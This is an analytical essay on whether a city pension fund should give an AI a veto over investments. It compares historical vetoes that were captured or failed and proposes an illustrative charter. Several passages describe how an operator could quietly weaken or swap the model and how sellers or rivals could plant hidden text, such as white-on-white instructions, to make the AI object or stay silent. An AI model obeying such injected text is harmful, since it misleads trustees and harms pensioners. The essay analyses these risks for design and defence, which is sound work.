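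The conflict at the tribunal ended in December 2016, when its president's term expired. His successor, whom Duda appointed, let the disputed judges hear cases, and the tribunal seldom obstructed the government after that.

Repairing the tribunal has proved harder than capturing it. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, and in March 2024 parliament declared that the three disputed judges were not judges. The government then stopped publishing the tribunal's judgments, a tactic its predecessor had used with less justification. Parliament passed bills to rebuild the tribunal, but Duda sent them to the tribunal itself for review. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the tribunal did not meet the standard of an independent and impartial court, but the ruling could not appoint new judges.

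Tusk's government also had to decide what to do about years of judgments in which the disputed judges had taken part. People had relied on some of those judgments in good faith. If the pension fund discovered that somebody had tampered with its AI two years ago, it would face a similar problem with every investment the AI had blocked or allowed since then.

### Dismissals in Turkey

A government can also leave a veto in place and replace the person who holds it. Turkey made its central bank independent in 2001, with a five-year term for the governor and limited grounds for dismissal. In July 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, the government issued decrees that removed the guaranteed term and let the president choose governors alone. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who holds the unusual view that high interest rates cause inflation, then dismissed three governors in less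 than two years:

| Date | Governor dismissed | Interest rate at the time | What the next governor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Murat Çetinkaya | 24% | Cut it to 8.25% within a year |
| November 2020 | Murat Uysal | 10.25% | Raised it to 19% by March 2021 |
| March 2021 | Naci Ağbal | 19%, after a rise two days earlier | Cut it to 14% by the end of the year |

Inflation was about 16% when Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal. It reached 36% by December 2021 and peaked above 85% in October 2022. Energy prices rose sharply everywhere that year, but euro area inflation peaked below 11%, so most of the difference probably came from Turkey's own policy. After his re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed governors who raised the interest rate from 8.5% to 50%, but inflation did not fall below 40% until 2025.

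The bank's power to set interest rates never changed on paper, but the dismissals probably had an effect beyond the governors who were removed, because each new governor knew what had happened to the last one. A governor who wanted to keep the job had good reason not to raise rates, and then Erdoğan had no need to dismiss anyone.

### The attempt to fire a Federal Reserve governor

The US Federal Reserve has stronger protection, and the courts have so far enforced it. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove one only "for cause", which the law does not define. No president had tried to do so until August 2025. That month, a housing official accused Lisa Cook, one of the governors, of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board, which she denies. President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, demanded her resignation and within days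 announced that he had fired her.

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The government had argued that only the president could judge what counted as cause. The majority replied that this would let presidents fire governors at will. It said that "cause" had to be substantial, and that courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct was and whether it related to the governor's work. Otherwise, any mistake could serve as a pretext, and governors would keep that in mind whenever they voted.

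The ruling rested on the narrower point that Trump had not shown Cook the evidence or given her a chance to respond, so he was free to try again. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that in October he set up a committee to question her at the White House. Its three members are his top economic adviser and two other officials he chose, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). On 17 November Cook's lawyer refused on her behalf, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports that the hearing is now due on 14 December. No court has decided whether the accusation, if true, would be sufficient cause.

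On the day that Cook kept her protection from removal, the Supreme Court ended it for officials at other American agencies. It ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, although Congress had allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case on which Congress had relied when it created independent agencies. The majority reasoned that officials who carry out the law exercise the president's power, so voters can hold the president responsible for them only if he can remove them. It left open whether the Federal Reserve was an exception.

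Three justices dissented and called the decision "egregiously wrong", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in that case but dissented in Cook's because she thought the two rulings were in tension. She asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?", as quoted by Talking Points Memo. A protection that depends on such an exception could disappear if one justice changed their mind.

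The biggest practical difference between Cook and Ağbal is that Ağbal lost his job overnight, while Cook has continued to vote on interest rates for more than a year since Trump said he had fired her. If the mayor's staff replaced the pension fund's AI and a trustee objected, the fund would likewise have to decide which model reviewed proposals during the dispute. If it was the new model, the mayor would only need the dispute to last until the board had voted on the property venture.

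### Abolition in Israel and the United States

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations and gave the post to Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could examine bills on subjects such as health, education and the environment, demand information from ministries, and ask for reasonable time to prepare an opinion. He could not reject a bill, but the delay could cause a bill to fail if it had to pass before a budget deadline or the end of a session, so he had something close to a suspensive veto.

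When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and in 2010 it removed the post from the law. Members complained about the cost and felt that he had interfered too much in their work. His fixed term had protected him from dismissal but did not protect the office after he left. The members he had delayed also decided whether to replace him, and the people he was supposed to help were too young to vote or not yet born.

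The United States lost a central bank in a similar way. The president appointed only 5 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, so it was fairly independent from day to day. But its charter, granted in 1816, lasted 20 years. Congress passed a bill to extend the charter in 1832, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed it. According to the Supreme Court's account in Cook's case, Jackson disliked a bank he could not control, and voters re-elected him easily. The country then had no central bank for almost 80 years and went through a series of financial panics.

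An expiry date also lets a veto's opponents end it on that day by doing nothing or by blocking a single bill. If the mayor can veto the council's decisions, a council majority may be unable to renew the AI's veto even if it wants to. That risk may be worth taking, because Jackson's opponents could at least see what he was doing and campaign against it, whereas an edit to an AI's prompt could go unnoticed.

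### Growth in Iran

Iran's Guardian Council shows how a veto can expand until its holders control the people who could limit it. The 1979 constitution gave the council 12 members. The Supreme Leader, the country's highest authority, chooses six clerics, and parliament elects six lawyers from a list that the judiciary draws up. The council's main job was to reject laws that conflicted with Islam or the constitution.

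In the 1980s Iran's Guardian Council blocked so many economic reforms that parliament could not govern. In 1988 Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, then Supreme Leader, created the Expediency Council to settle disputes between the two. This was a kind of override, but the Leader appointed the new council's members, so parliament still could not set an objection aside on its own.

The constitution also gave the Guardian Council the authority to supervise elections and to interpret the constitution. In 1991 the Council used its power of interpretation to rule that "supervision" covered every stage of an election, including deciding who could run for parliament. The next year it barred about a third of the candidates, including dozens of sitting members. In 2004 it barred more than 2,000. It had vetted presidential candidates from early on, and in 2021 it let only 7 of 592 applicants run.

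In 2002, President Mohammad Khatami proposed a bill to limit the power of Iran's Guardian Council over candidates. Parliament passed the bill, but the council used its power to reject any legislation to block it.

Parliament helped choose the council's members, which was supposed to keep the council in check, but this depended on voters being free to choose their parliament. By 1992 the council was deciding which candidates they could vote for. The constitution also gave the council both the power to block and the power to define what it could block. A vague word like "supervise" is dangerous if the veto holder has the final say on what it means.

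### Paralysis in Poland–Lithuania

Any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end a session and cancel all its laws with a single objection, because the Sejm treated each session's laws as one package. Nobles valued this power, called the liberum veto, because it gave them equal standing and forced majorities to win over every objector.

Its use became more extreme in steps:

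- In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused to let the Sejm extend its session, and it broke up without passing laws. Historians generally think he was acting for Janusz Radziwiłł, one of the magnates, the richest and most powerful nobles.
- In 1669 a deputy ended a session before its normal time was up.
- In 1688 the Sejm collapsed before it had even elected its speaker.
- Under King Augustus III, who died in 1763 after a reign of 30 years, only one Sejm managed to pass any laws.

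About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third passed nothing, mostly because of the veto. A few troublemakers are enough to produce this result. If each of the Sejm's roughly 170 deputies had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a session would have had only an 18% chance (0.99¹⁷⁰) of avoiding a veto.

The main safeguard was social pressure. Nobles expected one another to use the veto only as a last resort, and colleagues could plead with an objector or threaten him. When a magnate had paid a deputy to object, this pressure fell on the deputy, while the magnate stayed at home. Foreign governments also paid deputies. A ruler who wanted Poland to have a weak army could bribe one deputy instead of persuading a majority. In 1768 Russia made the Sejm accept a treaty that guaranteed the veto.

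In an emergency, nobles could also form a league called a confederation, and a Sejm held under one decided by majority vote. The Sejm that met in 1788 used this procedure and in May 1791 adopted a constitution that abolished the liberum veto. A group of magnates asked Russia for help, and Russia invaded the following year. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. The veto was one cause, because it had kept the Sejm from paying for a larger army when there was still time, but Poland's neighbours were also far stronger by then.

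### How an AI veto could fail in the same ways

Each of these failures has a counterpart at the pension fund:

| Failure | Earlier case | What could happen at the pension fund |
|---|---|---|
| Changing who decides | Hungary added judges and chose them without the opposition | The operator replaces the model or edits its instructions |
| Withholding inputs | Hungary ended citizens' general right to petition | Staff leave a damaging report out of the AI's papers |
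| Relabelling decisions | Hungary turned annulled laws into constitutional amendments | Staff split a purchase into parts too small for review |
| Routine override | Hungary answered one ruling after another with amendments | Trustees override every objection that matters to the mayor |
| Ignoring the veto | Poland left a judgment unpublished | Staff don't enter the AI's objection in the minutes |
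| Pressure on office-holders | Turkey dismissed governors who kept rates high | The mayor dismisses the official who runs the AI |
| Abolition | Israel did not fill the commissioner's post | The contract runs out and nobody renews it |
| Widening the remit | Iran's Guardian Council began to screen candidates for parliament | The AI starts to screen candidates for the board |
| Manipulation by outsiders | Magnates and foreign rulers paid deputies to object | A rival bidder hides instructions in a document |

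A dishonest operator could best avoid detection by weakening the model gradually. Most of Hungary's steps had some justification, such as filling vacant seats, and the operator could give equally good reasons for each update, such as lower costs or fewer false alarms. Suppose the model the council approved blocks 80% of bad proposals, and each of four updates lowers that by 5 percentage points. An auditor who compares each version only with the previous one would see four small changes. Comparing the latest version with the approved one would show that the AI now misses 40% of bad proposals, up from 20%.

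Withheld inputs are harder to spot because even a complete log of what the AI received omits what was withheld. Halmai reports that in 2012, after Hungary ended the general right to petition, only the ombudsman still used the power to challenge laws in general. A court in that position would strike down fewer laws, which might look like evidence that parliament had improved. At the fund, a fall in objections might mean that proposals were better, or that staff had become better at choosing what to upload. An auditor could tell which by collecting the papers for a few proposals each year directly from sellers and valuers.

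If the charter lets the AI review purchases above $20 million, investment staff could buy a $60 million building as four $15 million shares. The charter could require them to add related purchases together, but somebody must then decide which are related. If the staff decide, the limit will not restrain them much. If the AI's operator decides, the AI may gradually acquire a veto over small purchases, which is how the Guardian Council's powers grew.

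An attack on the AI's past decisions could also look harmless. When Hungary repealed its court's old rulings, the government said this would leave judges freer to think afresh. The Venice Commission answered that judges could already depart from earlier rulings if they gave reasons, and that lower courts would lose guidance they relied on. The operator of the fund's AI could argue similarly for deleting its file of past objections, perhaps by saying that the new model does not need them. The trustees could not then easily notice that the AI had objected to a deal in 2027 and approved an almost identical one in 2029.

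The mayor cannot intimidate the AI but can intimidate the people who upload the papers, certify the version and report faults. If the mayor dismisses one official after the AI blocks the property venture, the next may set the model up more cautiously, or choose a supplier whose models rarely object. The AI's records would not show the reason for either choice. Turkey's experience suggests that the official's job needs at least as much protection as the model.

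The AI's remit would probably start to widen with a sensible request. Suppose the AI has done well at finding trustees' conflicts of interest before votes. Somebody then suggests that it also check candidates for the board, to catch conflicts before they take office. Once candidates need the AI's approval, its operator has some control over who joins the board, and may be tempted to find conflicts in anyone who wants to end its contract.

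Outsiders can manipulate a language model by hiding instructions in documents it reads (prompt injection). In July 2025 Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. A dishonest seller might similarly hide an instruction to approve a property venture. A veto also makes the opposite attack worthwhile, because the attacker needs only one objection, as a magnate did in the Sejm. A rival who wants the same building could slip text into a surveyor's report that makes the AI object, then buy the building while the trustees argue. Running the model nine times and taking the majority would help little, because all nine runs would read the same hidden text.

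Adding more AIs with vetoes would make the fund easier to paralyse by accident and easier to attack. If each AI wrongly blocks 10% of good proposals and their errors are independent, three AIs would together block 27% of them, five would block 41% and ten would block 65%. An attacker who wanted to block a proposal would need to fool only the weakest AI. The Commonwealth's nobles gave everyone a veto to protect themselves from mistreatment, but this let anyone who could bribe a single deputy harm them all.

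### What is different about an AI

The people who captured Hungary's court had to do it in public. Parliament voted, newspapers printed the judges' names, and getting a majority took three years. An operator could secretly replace the fund's AI in a few minutes, so in this respect an AI veto is much easier to capture than a court.

Capture is also much easier to check for afterwards in an AI adviser than in a court. An auditor can give the proposals of 2029 to a saved copy of the model that the council approved, but nobody can ask the Hungarian judges of 2009, with the views they held then, how they would have ruled on the laws of 2013. If the saved copy objects to eight of the mayor's ten favourite projects and the current version objects to one, the council has evidence of capture. The update may still have been a genuine improvement, so the council would have to read the objections before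 deciding. The comparison also fails if staff gave both models the same incomplete papers.

This advantage depends on who keeps the copy. A dishonest operator who has the only copy can get rid of it. If the model is open-weight, a regulator or a court could hold another copy, along with the original instructions.

Human office-holders have the advantage that they can resist attempts to weaken their powers. After Hungary's parliament removed most of the court's power over taxes, the judges turned to human dignity as a ground for review. Poland's 12 judges met even though the law said they could not. Cook hired a lawyer and sued. If the operator tells the fund's AI to ignore property risks, the AI will most likely do so, and it has no standing to complain in court. An AI that fought its operator might be undesirable anyway, because people would find it harder to correct when it was wrong. Somebody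 else therefore has to notice the change and have the right to challenge it. At the fund, this would be dissenting trustees or pensioners.

The pensioners may at least be able to appeal to someone the mayor does not control. Fidesz could change Hungary's constitution, so hardly anyone inside the country could overrule it. Part of the remedy for the severance tax came from outside, when the European Court of Human Rights ruled in May 2013 that the tax had violated a dismissed civil servant's right to her property. A city pension fund, by contrast, is subject to a council, a regulator and the ordinary courts, and the mayor probably does not control all of them. If the mayor does control the council, the pensioners would need the right to take a complaint about the AI to a court or regulator whose members the mayor can't replace.

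## What would a defensible AI veto look like, and is it better than the alternatives?

Suppose the city council wants to give its pension fund's AI a veto that avoids the failures of earlier ones. As before, the fund has $950 million to cover pensions worth $1 billion, the council requires it to be at least 90% funded, and three of the five trustees owe their seats to the mayor. City law also forbids the trustees from putting more than a tenth of the fund into one venture.

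### An illustrative charter

The charter below is an illustration, and no fund has adopted it. A real charter would also need a lawyer's opinion on whether the trustees may accept such a limit.

| Clause | Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The AI may object only to commitments above $20 million that the fund could not undo within 90 days for less than 5% of their value, and only if they appear to break the 90% minimum or a written legal limit | The AI's remit spreads, as the Guardian Council's did in Iran |
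| Reasons | An objection has no effect unless it names the limit and the figures or passages that show the breach | Trustees can't tell whether to override it |
| Delay | An objection suspends the commitment for 30 days, and correcting the proposal does not restart the clock | A mistaken objection blocks a good investment for ever |
| Override | Four trustees can go ahead at once if they publish their reasons, and after 30 days three can | The mayor's three trustees ignore the objection the same day |
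| Control | A review panel fixes the model version, approves every change to it or its instructions, sets the assumed return on investments and decides which purchases belong together | The mayor's staff edit the instructions or split a purchase into small parts |
| Record | The fund keeps a full record of each review, and publishes the objection, the votes and the reasons within two days | Staff leave an awkward objection out of the minutes |
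| Breakdown | If the AI does not report within two working days, an outside actuary does the review | A server failure stops the board's work or lets a bad proposal through |
| Expiry | The power ends after two years unless the council renews it in a separate vote, and the trustees cannot suspend it | The veto outlives its support, or the trustees switch it off for a day |

The panel has three members. The city's elected auditor names one, the pensioners elect one and the state pension regulator names the third, so neither the mayor nor the board's majority controls it.

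The veto's scope is narrow enough to pass most of Tucker's tests for delegation, but the AI can't block a bad investment that stays within the charter's limits. Suppose the seller of a property counts one building twice, and the fund pays $90 million for something worth $60 million. The fund would still be 92% funded and below the cap on single ventures, so the AI could only comment.

The veto lasts only two years because the council is granting it on little evidence. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar two-year limit for an AI company that agrees to be bound by a public assembly's decisions. But the council will not learn much about the AI's reliability from two years of vetoes. If the AI objects three times a year, the council will have only six objections to judge. An AI that is right 60% of the time has a 23% chance of being right in at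 least five of the six, compared with 89% for an AI that is right 90% of the time. The council should therefore also test the AI on old proposals before renewing the power.

### A correct veto

The mayor's three trustees vote to put $90 million into a property venture, just under the cap of $95 million. On page 2,140 of the contract, the AI finds that the fund must also guarantee up to $40 million of the builder's loans. Guarantees count towards the cap under city law, so the total commitment is $130 million, nearly 14% of the fund.

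- On day 0 the AI names the cap and the page. The other two trustees read the clause and vote against an override, which fails with three votes.
- On day 2 the fund publishes the objection and the votes, so the council, the pensioners and the press can read them.
- On day 12 the seller, who would rather lose the guarantee than the sale, cuts it to $4 million.
- On day 13 the AI reviews the new contract and withdraws its objection, and the board approves the investment.

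The three trustees get the venture they wanted, with much less risk to the pensioners. If the AI had been able to comment but not veto, they could have signed the original contract on day 0.

If the seller refuses to change the contract, the three trustees can approve it on day 30. The AI has no further power, but the cap is still law, so a pensioner who has used the 30 days to get a court order can stop them. If nobody goes to court, the veto only delays the contract.

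### A mistaken veto in a market emergency

Interest rates jump, and the fund's assets fall to $910 million. The fund's swaps, contracts that protect it against falling interest rates, have lost value, so its bank demands $60 million in collateral by the next evening. British pension funds faced similar demands in September 2022 and sold so many government bonds to meet them that the Bank of England had to step in.

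The trustees decide to sell a stake in a toll road. The stake is worth $80 million, but a buyer in a hurry will pay only $68 million, which would leave the fund with $898 million. The AI compares this with the $1 billion that the fund owed last month, calculates that the fund would be 89.8% funded, and suspends the sale.

The AI has mixed figures from two dates. Higher interest rates also reduce today's value of future pensions, so the fund now owes only $930 million and would be 97% funded after the sale. The fund's actuary points this out, and four trustees override the AI's objection that afternoon.

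The override depends on four trustees understanding the mistake in time. If each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the override succeeds 92% of the time, or 66% if one trustee is on a plane. If it fails, the bank can close the swaps, which would leave the fund unprotected if interest rates fall back.

The council could improve the charter by letting two of the panel's three members cancel an objection that rests on a plain factual error. If each member has the same 90% chance of seeing the error, this raises the chance that the objection is cancelled from 66% to about 99%. It also gives the mayor more reason to try to influence the panel.

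### A veto caused by planted text

All five trustees vote to buy an office building for $40 million. A rival bidder has hidden a sentence in the surveyor's report, in white text on a white page, saying that the buyer must pay for a $70 million clean-up. The AI calculates a total of $110 million and objects that the purchase would exceed the cap.

The clause on reasons limits the damage because it requires the AI to cite the page. A trustee opens the page and can't find the sentence the AI relied on. A technician finds the hidden text within an hour, and the trustees override the objection and publish what happened.

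A forged letter that looked like ordinary correspondence from the environmental regulator would be more effective, because the trustees would have to ask the regulator whether it was real. If the answer took four days and the seller's offer closed in three, the rival would get the building.

### Where the charter still fails

Most of these protections take effect only when the AI objects. If the seller of the property venture hides an instruction in the text to ignore the guarantee, and the AI obeys it, the AI raises no objection, so nobody has to vote and the minutes record a clean review. A second model that reads images of the pages instead of their text might catch this trick, but not a guarantee the seller has kept in a separate letter.

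Trustees may also take the absence of an objection from the AI as approval. After 18 months without one, a busy trustee might stop reading contracts. The two dissenters in the first case could check page 2,140 because the AI's objection identified it. Without an objection, they would have had to find the page themselves.

Sellers can also write contracts that fall just outside the charter's definition of irreversible. The AI cannot veto a commitment that the fund could cancel for 4.9% of its value, even if the trustees do not intend to cancel it. The panel can close such gaps, but each change widens the AI's remit a little.

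### A duty to comply or explain

The simplest alternative is to let the AI give advice that the trustees must either follow or publicly answer before they sign. British listed companies have had a similar duty since the 1990s: they must follow a code of good governance or explain why they did not. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 of these companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies departing from the code often gave shareholders standard explanations that contained little information.

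Advice without a veto can still improve the analysis behind a proposal. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee checks the evidence for new regulations but cannot stop a minister from going ahead. Its post *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. About 70% were good enough when departments first submitted them, and 95% were by the end of the process. These figures measure only the quality of the analysis, which can be good even when the policy is bad.

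Sweden's experience is less encouraging. According to the Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026), only 41% of the impact assessments the Council reviewed in 2025 were acceptable, down from about 60% in recent years. A change in the kinds of proposals it received might explain some of the fall, but the Council's regular criticism did not prevent it.

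Advice can also arrive too late. The British committee publishes *RPC statements explaining missing impact assessments and opinions* when a department submits its evidence after the deadline, sometimes when the bill is already before Parliament. In April 2025 Parliament passed a law in a single day to keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. The committee finished its review almost eight months later, on 8 December, according to its notice on the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025). Britain might have lost the furnaces if Parliament had had to wait for the review, so the case supports advice over a veto in emergencies, even though this advice came too late to inform the vote.

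At the pension fund, this duty would work better than the AI veto in the second and third cases. The trustees would write a paragraph about the mixed dates or the hidden text and carry on. But in the first case, the mayor's three trustees could write that the builder is unlikely to default, then sign the contract the same afternoon.

### Giving the veto to people

The council could instead give the veto to an independent official, who would use the AI as an advisor. The official would probably notice that last month's liabilities were out of date and would phone the surveyor about the clean-up. The pensioners would also have someone to question, sue or replace.

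How much this helps depends on how well the official filters the AI's objections. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, an absolute AI veto stopped 72 bad proposals and 56 good ones. If an official upholds 90% of the AI's sound objections but only 30% of its mistaken ones, 65 bad proposals and 17 good ones are stopped. This is better than the absolute veto unless the harm from a bad proposal is more than about five times the benefit from a good one.

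An official with weaker judgment might not be worth having. Staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline followed 66% of their software's correct alerts and 57% of its mistaken ones. Child welfare is very different from investment, but an official with those rates would stop only 48 bad proposals and block 32 good ones. The fund would do better with the AI alone if a bad proposal cost at least as much as a good one earned.

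The other danger is that the official will not dare to use the veto. An official with a veto must choose to obstruct the mayor, who may control the office's budget, whereas an AI's objection takes effect without anyone making that choice. The council can protect the official with a fixed term, but Turkey's central bankers also had fixed terms until the government abolished them.

Sahoo and colleagues would give the veto to a committee. They want to stop harmful military uses of research and do not propose an AI advisor, but a pension fund could adapt their sample charter. The committee has eight members: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. A veto needs five votes within 30 days of a request. The committee publishes its reasons and reviews each veto every year, and the researcher can appeal to a separate board.

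Sahoo and colleagues use institutional review boards, nuclear non-proliferation and export controls as their three precedents. In the United States, institutional review boards must approve research on human subjects before it begins. They can block studies, but Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the boards vary in quality and that the institutions they supervise can capture them.

The sample charter does not fully match their argument. They want affected communities to hold the veto directly, but the charter gives those communities two of the eight seats. The three researchers and the lawyer could together defeat any veto, because only four votes would remain. If the pension fund wanted its pensioners to hold the veto, it would need to give them more seats, or let fewer members impose a short delay while the full committee decided.

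Sahoo and colleagues respond to the risk of capture by arguing that imperfect control is better than none. That argument is weaker for a pension fund, which already has auditors, courts and a regulator. The committee would handle the guarantee and the planted text well, but it would have to meet within hours to be useful when the bank wanted its collateral.

### The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board

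Badly prepared proposals from the European Commission already face something close to a suspensive veto. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the Commission's impact assessments, which set out the likely effects of a proposed law. The Board's chair and four other members are senior Commission officials, and four are outside experts. Members serve full-time for a single three-year term, which can be extended by up to a year in exceptional circumstances.

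The Board judges the evidence for a law, not whether the law is a good idea. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations or negative. After a negative opinion, the department has to revise and resubmit its assessment. If the Board rejects it twice, only one of the Commission's vice-presidents can put the proposal to the commissioners, who then decide whether to go ahead.

Both stages have had visible effects. In 2025, a negative opinion on the Digital Networks Act, a proposed telecoms law, upset hopes of publishing a draft by the end of the year, according to Digital Watch's *EU members raise concerns over the Digital Networks Act*. The department resubmitted its assessment in November. In its second opinion on *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act* (2025), the Board asked for more changes but no third submission, and the Commission published the proposal on 21 January 2026.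 Earlier, the Board had twice rejected the assessment for a law requiring large companies to check their suppliers for human rights and environmental abuses. The vice-president let that proposal go forward, and the Commission adopted it in February 2022.

That case also attracted lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023), which campaigns against corporate influence, complained that the Danish business group DI had written to the Board about the law and later boasted about it. The European Ombudsman (2024) responded with suggestions about the Board's membership and its dealings with lobbyists. A body that can hold up a law is worth lobbying even if it judges only the paperwork, and the pension fund's review panel would be worth lobbying for the same reason.

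The Board's greatest weakness is that it can hold up a proposal only if the Commission prepares an impact assessment. The Board reviewed 50 assessments in 2023, according to its *RSB Annual Report 2023*, but only three in 2024, when elections interrupted the Commission's work. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) counts 116 proposals under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure in 2025. Only 38 of them came with an impact assessment, while 43 had a less demanding staff document, which the Commission could publish up to three months after the proposal.

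Many proposals are too minor or technical to need an assessment. But the Commission's first six "omnibus" packages of 2025 amended more than 50 EU laws, and RegWatchEurope, a network of national watchdogs, found that none came with an assessment. The Commission often defended such omissions by citing urgency. The European Ombudsman (2025) investigated three such cases, on company law, migrant smuggling and farm policy, and found that the Commission had not justified the urgency well enough.

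The Commission changed its rules in April 2026. Under *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Board still grades the assessments for major proposals, but gives only recommendations on urgent or "targeted" ones. In extremely urgent cases, a single commissioner can waive the usual requirements. The Commission expects the Board to review more proposals because of these changes.

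More reviews may not give the Board more power to delay proposals. Its opinion on a tax package, *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation*, called for "substantial improvements" but gave no grade. The legal scholar Alberto Alemanno points out in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the Commission decides which proposals count as targeted or urgent, and that the Board cannot review a claim of urgency.

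For this reason, the illustrative charter does not let three trustees declare an emergency. They would have good reason to declare one when the bank wanted its collateral, but they could also call the property venture urgent, because sellers can always mention another buyer. The rule increases the risk in real emergencies in order to prevent false ones. For the same reason, the panel decides which commitments the AI reviews.

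### AI advisors that debate each other

*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) proposes that language models replace the human experts who advise democratic assemblies, while people continue to deliberate and vote. The models would have no power to block anything. Several models with different training would check each other's answers, argue opposing positions and write dissenting opinions. Špecián thinks this would expose assumptions that a single confident answer might conceal, including values that a developer has built into a model.

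Some evidence suggests that debate helps people judge questions they can't research themselves. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people questions about long stories they hadn't read. They answered correctly 84% of the time after two people who had read the story argued for different answers, compared with 74% after they questioned a single advisor who might have been defending the wrong one. Pension trustees with a 3,000-page contract are in a similar position, although the questions about the stories had answers that the researchers could look up.

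In the first case, a model assigned to oppose the property venture would have reason to look for the guarantee. In the second, an opposing model might point out that the liabilities were a month old. The planted text would be harder to catch, because both models could read the same false sentence and argue about what it meant.

Špecián also argues that voting cancels out many of the advisors' errors, because different representatives receive different bad advice. But the errors cancel out only if they are mostly independent, and they would not be if all five trustees consulted the same model.

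Debate would work well alongside any of the other arrangements, because it improves the advice before anyone has taken a public position. On its own, it cannot stop trustees who know about the guarantee and want to sign anyway.

| Arrangement | Hidden guarantee | Mistaken objection in an emergency | Planted clean-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI veto under the charter | Others get 30 days to act | Four trustees can override it the same day | Quick override if the trick is easy to expose |
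| Comply or explain | Three trustees can explain and sign at once | Almost no delay | Almost no delay |
| Official with AI advice | Can stop it, if willing to defy the mayor | Would probably spot the error | Would probably check with the surveyor |
| Committee of eight | Can stop it with five votes | Too slow unless it can meet within hours | Would probably check |
| Scrutiny board | Two rejections send it to a higher authority | Needs an exemption that trustees could abuse | Depends on how closely members check |
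| Debating AI advisors | Harder to overlook, but nothing stops the trustees | May expose the error before the vote | Both models may believe the false text |

### Is any AI veto worth having?

A critic could accept everything in the charter and still reject the veto. Honest trustees who can check an objection will act on it even if it is only advice, and an objection that nobody can check only gives power to whoever controls the model. The veto therefore helps only against trustees who understand the objection and want to go ahead anyway, and the charter delays them by just 30 days. In return, the council must pay for a panel, an actuary and regular tests. The veto also gives rivals a new way to sabotage the fund's purchases and trustees an excuse to stop reading contracts. Nobody has yet shown that an AI veto improves a real board's decisions.

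The best reply is that the delay gives people outside the boardroom time to act. The mayor's three trustees may never change their minds about the guarantee, but a pensioner, the auditor or the regulator might be able to stop them. If the AI can only advise, these people may not hear about the problem until after the trustees have signed. A court can block a sale much more easily than it can recover money the seller has already spent.

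The critic could answer that a waiting period would do the same without a veto. The fund could publish the AI's advice on every large, irreversible commitment and wait 30 days before signing. But this would delay good investments too. If the fund makes 40 such commitments a year and each delay costs $150,000 on average, the rule costs $6 million a year. If the AI instead chooses which commitments should wait, and suspends only four, the cost falls to $600,000.

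This reply justifies a temporary veto, not an absolute one, and only where someone outside the board has the power and motive to act within 30 days. It supports having an official advised by an AI at least as strongly, if that official can suspend a commitment and is someone whom the mayor can't dismiss. A fund with such an official should give them the AI's advice. The AI veto is more attractive to a fund whose only watchdog is a mayoral appointee.

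The council could find out whether it needs the veto by running the charter for a year without the suspension. The AI would publish its objections, and the trustees could still sign at once. If they never signed within 30 days of a sound objection, advice was enough. If they did sign within that time, the council would know which commitments a suspension would have delayed, and could ask the auditor and the pensioners how they would have used the delay.
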